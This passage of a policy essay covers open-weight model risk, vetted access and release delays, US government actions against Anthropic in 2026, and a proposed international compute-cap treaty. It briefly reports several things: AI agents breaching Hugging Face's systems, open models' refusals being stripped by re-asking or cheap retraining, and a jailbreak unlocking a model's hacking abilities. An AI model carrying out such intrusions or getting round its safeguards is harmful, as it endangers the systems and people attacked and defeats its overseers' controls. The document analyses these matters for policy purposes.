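In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging these dangers by "marginal risk", which is how much an open model adds to a threat beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An assessor names a specific threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse. The assessor then considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse.

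The test helps counter vague alarm. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds no risk if a library book explains it equally well. But the result depends on the baseline. If each new open model makes some attack 10% more likely than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, even though ten releases together make the attack about 2.6 times as likely. Assessors should therefore also compare each release with a fixed point in the past.

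Evaluators usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities, but the public gets the version with the safeguards on. An open model can therefore be much weaker than the best closed model and still be the most capable one that will help a criminal.

### The lag behind closed models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body within the Commerce Department, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability (CAISI 2026). The lag is shorter in hacking. UK AISI found that the best open models there matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, resembled an American model from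 December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in hacking.

Kimi K3 was less dangerous than the commotion around it implied, at least for cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained enough control to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

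Within weeks, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to the leading closed models. In the company's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 54.4% on the browser test, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview only five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model completed three at least once, a record for an open model in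 Irregular's tests, but still trailed the leading closed ones.

So a general verdict on open weights would have been wrong for one of these two models. Cost also matters. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with an older Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

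The best evidence for the letter's view comes from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse the attack records, but commercial closed models refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The company instead used an open model on its own machines. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2.

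Hugging Face needed help immediately and could get it only from a model it controlled. The intruders were also closed models, so keeping their weights private had not contained them. However, other models refused to help because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Developers could fix this by approving security teams in advance, although a victim may not know it needs approval until the attack has begun. One incident cannot show whether downloadable models help attackers or defenders more overall.

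Attackers also use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. In August, the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Neither case shows how much risk open models add, because the attackers might have succeeded with other tools.

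In principle, defenders have advantages in software, because they can search their own code before an attacker sees it and copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But finding a flaw protects people only once they install the repair. If a flaw affects 10,000 organisations and 95% of them fix it within a month, 500 are still exposed, probably those with the fewest staff. Releasing models openly therefore helps well-run organisations most, and gives attackers better tools against the rest.

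Biology looks much worse for defenders. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Giving every defender the same model might speed up a vaccine's design, but manufacturing and distribution would still cause the delays that weaken Tabarrok's case for antidotes.

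A biological attack, like a chemical one, would also require practical skill, and Amodei accepts that how much of that skill AI can replace is an empirical question. The hacking tests don't measure this, and UK AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. The biological case for restricting open models is based less on measurement than the cyber case, but the possible harm is far greater.

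### Safeguards inside the weights

An open model would be much safer if its protections survived in downloaded copies, but current protections seldom do. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The House committee estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's protections would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

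A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The filtered models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. Amodei mentions related work by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another possible way to make open models safer.

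Filtering will probably work less well against hacking. Facts about pathogens are a small part of a model's training, but the skill of attacking software overlaps heavily with the skill of writing it, so a developer can't easily remove hacking ability from a model it sells for coding. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, and its ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended.

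### Vetted access, delay and testing

Developers can give the strongest version of a model only to approved users, a middle course between publishing it at once and never publishing it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before outsiders had comparable models. This head start is a substantial benefit, but if open models catch up within five months, defenders have no longer than that to repair the flaws they find.

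Vetted access is also open to Howard's objection that a few insiders get the full model and everyone else gets a weaker one. Someone has to choose those insiders, and the White House framework left unclear who would count as a "trusted partner" and whether foreign governments could qualify. A published standard, fast decisions and a right of appeal would make vetted access easier to defend. A way to approve victims for access in an emergency would deal with Hugging Face's problem.

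A developer can delay the release of a model's weights instead of withholding them permanently. Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Fasano and colleagues could still get past the safeguards a month later, so the delay did not make the published model hard to misuse. It may have let the partners fix some flaws, but two weeks is short for that. A delay would protect people better if it lasted until the makers of the most important software had fixed the flaws the model could find, with a maximum length so that it could not become a permanent ban.

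Testing could show which models need such treatment. Evaluators should test an open model with its refusals removed, since attackers will use it that way. They should also retrain it on dangerous material to see what it can learn. A closed model can reasonably get credit for monitoring and safeguards that its developer controls. The same rule could then produce different results for open and closed models without penalizing openness itself.

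Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose a three-month test would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits and catch 80% of the models that would otherwise cause a $1 trillion disaster. Testing is then worthwhile if more than about one model in 800 is that dangerous. For a model well behind those already online, the chance is probably much lower, and a long test would be a waste.

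American rules cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Testing only American developers' models would miss the strongest open models of 2026 and hold back the American alternative that the House committees want. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. Z.ai's short delay in releasing its weights is slight evidence for this. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said it was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its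 reason for holding back weights.

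## What happened when the US government used security powers against an AI developer?

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, an American AI developer, while leaving Chinese open models on the market. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline worldwide. The June order is the closest the United States has come to blocking a model's release, so it is more direct evidence of how officials might use a power to block releases. The March dispute is more relevant to how officials treat a developer that publicly disagrees with them.

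### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a limited group of customers. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

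The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

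Both grounds were new in this setting. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown also points out that officials had never used a country-specific rule to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. Because the letter went to one company and set no general standard, other developers could not tell which of their models might be controlled next.

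Export law also covers foreigners inside the country. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, because the engineer could take the knowledge there. Applied to a chatbot, the rule means that a Canadian nurse working in Ohio on a temporary visa could not ask Fable 5 a question unless Anthropic had a licence.

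Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that sorting them is hard because many people never log in to Anthropic. Their employers have built the model into sales software or coding tools that send it requests automatically. Even a check that caught 99.9% of 10 million foreign nationals using a model would miss 10,000 of them, and each one's access could count as an unlicensed export.

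### The evidence and the protest

The Independent's *'Dangerous' AI ban could leave US defenses exposed, experts warn* (2026) reported that the order followed a warning from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Officials feared that the jailbreak would let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. The company also said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had given no detailed evidence that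 outsiders could compare with its account.

The order was poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the export law that let the department act immediately applied only to foreigners. The order protected the public from American attackers only because Anthropic could not comply by restricting foreigners alone.

Cybersecurity experts, including researchers from Adobe and Nvidia, argued in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, that taking advanced tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing so quickly. This argument is strong if attackers already had other models that were nearly as good. If Fable 5 was much better than anything else attackers could get, a short suspension might have hurt them more than it hurt defenders.

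On 26 June a second letter allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's own foreign employees to work with it. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so a few organisations regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before the public regained Fable 5.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, says that Fable 5 would now pass some routine coding and debugging to an older model, so some customers got back a less useful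 product. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the department.

The order also affected people who had no vote in the United States. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Restricting access to a technology for safety reasons can thus encourage other governments to build a version that the United States cannot control.

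### The supply chain dispute

The March dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

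In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, while the declaration treated it as a threat.

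Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal declaration followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the exchange with the contractor was a misunderstanding.

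An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object in the middle of a mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. But Lin found that Anthropic could not alter, shut down or even observe a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to supply a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which would have removed the uncertainty. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic went much further than switching suppliers.

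### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
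| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | The Pentagon had ample support for saying so |
| Was the action retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Lin set the declaration aside | The declaration stands |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its statements, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the action. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same regardless of the statements. Lin relied partly on a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On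 4 March, a day after the formal declaration, Michael also wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected that argument, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without calling them a danger.

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but did not think it had caused the declaration. The majority's view is plausible for a narrow decision to remove Claude from military systems, since the dispute began over a contract term. Retaliation better explains the wider measures that were also before Lin, including the president's order to every agency and the ban on all dealings with contractors, because neither was needed to protect military computers.

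The appeals court also split over the meaning of "manipulate". The majority thought the word covered any skilful control of a product, so a company that openly enforces its own terms can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage, because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers.

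Neither ruling is final. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

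### The case for limits on the government

Many outsiders filed friend-of-the-court briefs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a joint brief from FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups. Former judges, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic. The OpenAI and Google employees did so even though their employers stood to gain if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government.

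In California, 38 people who work on AI told Lin that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology, including its potential for "catastrophic misuse". This is a safety argument as well as a free-speech argument, because researchers who expect the government to punish their employer for public criticism may keep quiet about a danger that officials need to know about. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation raised different objections, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief. It said the government's actions threatened the free market and lacked an "intelligible principle", the guidance Congress must provide when it delegates power.

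EFF and Cato have since extended the complaint beyond this case. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) write for EFF that the administration's approach to AI safety has been "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues for Cato that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that restraining the government is as urgent as restraining the companies. Someone who believes advanced AI is dangerous can still accept this argument. If anything, greater danger strengthens the argument, because officials will more easily justify using their powers.

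A government can also do much of the damage before a court intervenes. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the sanctions, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in place. Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the declaration it was reviewing. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

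### How voluntary review can become compulsory

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump had promised a lighter approach in an executive order signed on 2 June. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to lead work on a secret test of models' hacking abilities. Models above a threshold would be called "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to trusted partners, whom the government and developers would choose together.

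The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet the NSA's threshold, because the criteria are classified and the public cannot comment on them. The executive order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licences, but this protects companies less than it seems to, because the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, for example, relied on export law when it demanded a licence for Fable 5.

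A company may join a voluntary scheme because staying out could put it at a disadvantage. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect that developers who decline could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray adds that once most of an industry follows a voluntary practice, it can become the expected standard of care. A developer that skipped the review might then have more trouble defending itself in a lawsuit after an accident.

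Fear of a harsher measure can have the same effect. Suppose a 30-day wait for a review costs a developer $50 million, and a sudden shutdown would cost it $300 million. If refusing the review raises the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 25%, refusal adds an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer will accept the wait although no law requires it. The government doesn't have to threaten anyone openly, and the less predictable it is, the more cautious companies will be.

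OpenAI's behaviour in June is consistent with this. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process wasn't optimal. OpenAI may have complied because it feared a similar order, was concerned about the model's abilities or wanted to stay on good terms with officials. The change was clearer for Anthropic, which had to cooperate on future models to keep Fable 5 on sale. Only four weeks after the start of a scheme that disclaimed licensing, Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, said that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

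Voluntary review also gives a developer no decision it can rely on. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, but the order still came three days after the launch. A licence looks like a heavier burden, but a company that holds one can usually demand reasons before the government revokes it.

### Haste, coercion and unsuitable laws

Officials had a serious reason to act fast in June if they believed that a way to unlock Fable's hacking abilities was about to spread. In that case, publishing the details would have helped attackers, and a hearing would have given them time. On 30 June the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown, though doubtful about the law, accepts that reports of the models' abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.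 Urgency can therefore explain why the letter came on a Friday evening and lacked detail, but it explains less well why the department wanted promises about future models before it would lift the order.

Urgency is a poor explanation for the events of March. The two sides had negotiated for months, Hegseth set the deadline himself, and the government allowed up to six months to phase out Claude. Gregory writes in *From oversight to coercion* that the US military was still using Claude to select targets in Iran a week after the ban. A government that expected sabotage would be unlikely to keep using the model during a war.

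Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues that authoritarian governments use safety rules to make companies obey. This argument fits the March dispute much better than the June order, because in March officials openly connected the penalty to what Anthropic had said. In June they also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, although OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and they withdrew the Fable order after 18 days. These actions do not look like a campaign to destroy one company. But a power can be arbitrary without malice, because an official who can act without published criteria may treat two similar models differently by accident.

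The two episodes involved the same company and the same administration within four months, and resentment from the first may have influenced the second. They are also well known because they went badly, and any sensible, quiet uses of the same powers elsewhere may not have led to lawsuits or headlines. So the episodes can't be used to estimate how often a licensing agency would abuse its authority, and nobody can say whether the June order prevented an attack. They do show that a government can intervene in AI releases without a licensing law, since officials used existing laws to take a leading model off the market in an evening.

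Anthropic attributes the officials' actions to the lack of a suitable law. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials did stretch an older law in each episode, one written to control exports and the other to protect military systems from sabotage. Under the strictest version of the company's policy framework, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June as an emergency measure, but it would soon have had to justify the order in court.

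The March dispute shows that statutory limits on security powers can offer less protection than expected. The laws Hegseth used already required him to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found no record that he had considered any alternative, so the requirement protected Anthropic in that court. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude, so the same kind of requirement did not protect the company there.

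Lawsuits can also be too slow. Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, but the Fable order lasted only 18 days. A customer with employees in Canada sued over that order, and the department withdrew it within weeks. A right to sue is of little use against an emergency block that ends before a judge can rule. A developer in that position would need the government's evidence within a day or two and a hearing within the week.

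## Can AI development be limited worldwide without concentrating too much power?

The American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two newest models offline everywhere, but it did not slow developers in Beijing. A limit on every developer would require many governments to agree, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors cannot track ideas or search every laptop, so most proposals for a worldwide limit rely on counting chips.

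### Why proposals start with chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is the easiest of these to govern. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to sell. Officials can count chips and calculate their computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually in one large building with a power supply that is hard to hide.

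Very few companies can make these chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones or ordinary computers.

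Governments could enforce a limit in several ways. A register would record where the chips are and who owns them. Cloud companies and developers could report large training runs, and inspectors could visit data centres to check both. The most intrusive method would be to build a lock into the chips, similar to those on nuclear weapons, that could prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had approved it. Sastry and colleagues point out that such a lock could stop a reckless government or company from acting alone, but would also give every party with a veto enormous power over technical progress.

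### The draft treaty of 2025

The worldwide cap that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI shows how these methods might work together. Earlier proposals include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and hardware in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

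| Activity | What the treaty would require |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Nothing |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only training methods from an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | A ban, with the same possible exceptions |
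| Owning a linked set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Registration and a monitored site |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. They set the ban below the level developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Under the ban, people could keep using those models but could not train another general-purpose model on that scale.

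Each country would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters and bring them into monitored sites, and would then update its register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and official approval. Private owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but would have to switch off a cluster if inspectors could not tell what it was doing.

The treaty would also restrict research on better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Where it banned such research, it would also ban funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations to check compliance.

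A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any signatory could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that had never joined, and the other signatories would agree not to retaliate. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A company that broke the limit to improve its translation software would therefore fall under the same presumption as a secret military programme. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, which ought to protect the company, but each government would judge this for itself before acting.

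### Whom it would affect, and for how long

The treaty would cover many more people than the few companies at the frontier. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump later revoked. Sastry and colleagues estimated that such a run would cost at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory or a start-up could afford. The treaty would require approval for runs ten thousand times smaller. Sixteen H100 chips could complete one in about a week, for roughly $16,000 at the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used. A start-up or a university could easily cross this threshold by accident, though a hobbyist seldom would.

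Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Interviews could focus on the technical staff, but the research ban would apply to everyone, including the tens of millions who may know the basics of AI.

A fixed limit on chips would weaken every year as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years at that rate of progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days. To maintain the original protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, as Howard warned.

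The research ban is meant to prevent this. If nobody finds better methods, the thresholds can stay where they are. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, so the treaty restricts researchers' freedom partly to protect everyone else's privacy. That protection depends on the ban working, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably block the part that covers publishing.

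A rule aimed only at the most capable models of the day avoids this problem. Sastry and colleagues observe that the cost of any particular ability falls while the cost of reaching the frontier has kept rising, so a licensing law could raise its threshold over time and still cover only a few companies. A permanent cap on ability, by contrast, has to cover more developers as the cost of reaching the capped level falls.

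### Power in the hands of two governments

An Executive Council would run the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the council could act, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that carried out inspections. Together they could amend the treaty without a vote by the other signatories. Enforcement could include hardware that let the council switch off chips remotely.

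The vetoes would stop either government from using this system alone, which would guard against a single world authority. They would protect other countries much less, because the United States and China could agree to tighten the limits on everyone else's AI, and countries that objected would have little recourse. This resembles Hadshar's worry that a few governments might divide the world between them.

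The vetoes also weaken enforcement against the two countries most able to cheat. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consent, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would have to rely on its spies and, if they found a violation, choose between tolerating it and attacking a nuclear power.

Reversing the treaty would be harder still. It has no expiry date, and either member could veto a permanent loosening of the limits. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A newly elected American government that considered the cap a mistake could not simply repeal it. The draft has better safeguards for short emergencies. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change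 would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, whereas an American president can renew an emergency without anyone's approval.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty, but they think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to the assumption that doing nothing preserves the current balance of power. The argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the treaty would then concentrate power now to prevent a later concentration that might never happen.

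The case for the treaty also requires more than proof of danger. The draft starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now, than it does for the danger itself. A reader could accept the danger and still prefer a narrower limit.

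The treaty could still lead to concentrated power. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and the world had a single, globally monitored AI project. Such a project would again raise the question of who should control it.

### Dangers that supporters acknowledge

Sastry and colleagues support governing AI through compute but warn that governments can use this power to violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Records of what people compute may reveal private information or trade secrets. Rules that burden computing could slow economic growth, and companies may try to use the controls against their rivals. A remote off switch meant for regulators would also attract hackers, who could use it to shut down other people's machines.

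They propose five safeguards:

- Leave consumer hardware, small AI systems and chips not designed for AI outside the controls.
- Collect as little private information as possible, and protect it well.
- Use controls on compute only for harms that governments must prevent in advance, because nobody could pay for them afterwards.
- Review the thresholds and the list of controlled technology at least once a year.
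- Write limits on the regulator into law, with court review, public reports, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

The MIRI draft meets some of these conditions. It exempts very small clusters, and it would offer whistleblowers asylum as well as protection from dismissal. But only governments could use its dispute procedure. A researcher whose work the technical body prohibited could not appeal to any international court, and would need help from a national court or a sympathetic government.

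Even a well-run limit on training compute would miss some dangers. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as general models like GPT-4. A specialised model that helped design a pathogen might need as few. The limit also wouldn't stop people from cheaply stripping the safeguards from open models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may affect when a dangerous ability spreads more than whether it does, and that society should use the delay to build defences.

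### Inspections that reveal less

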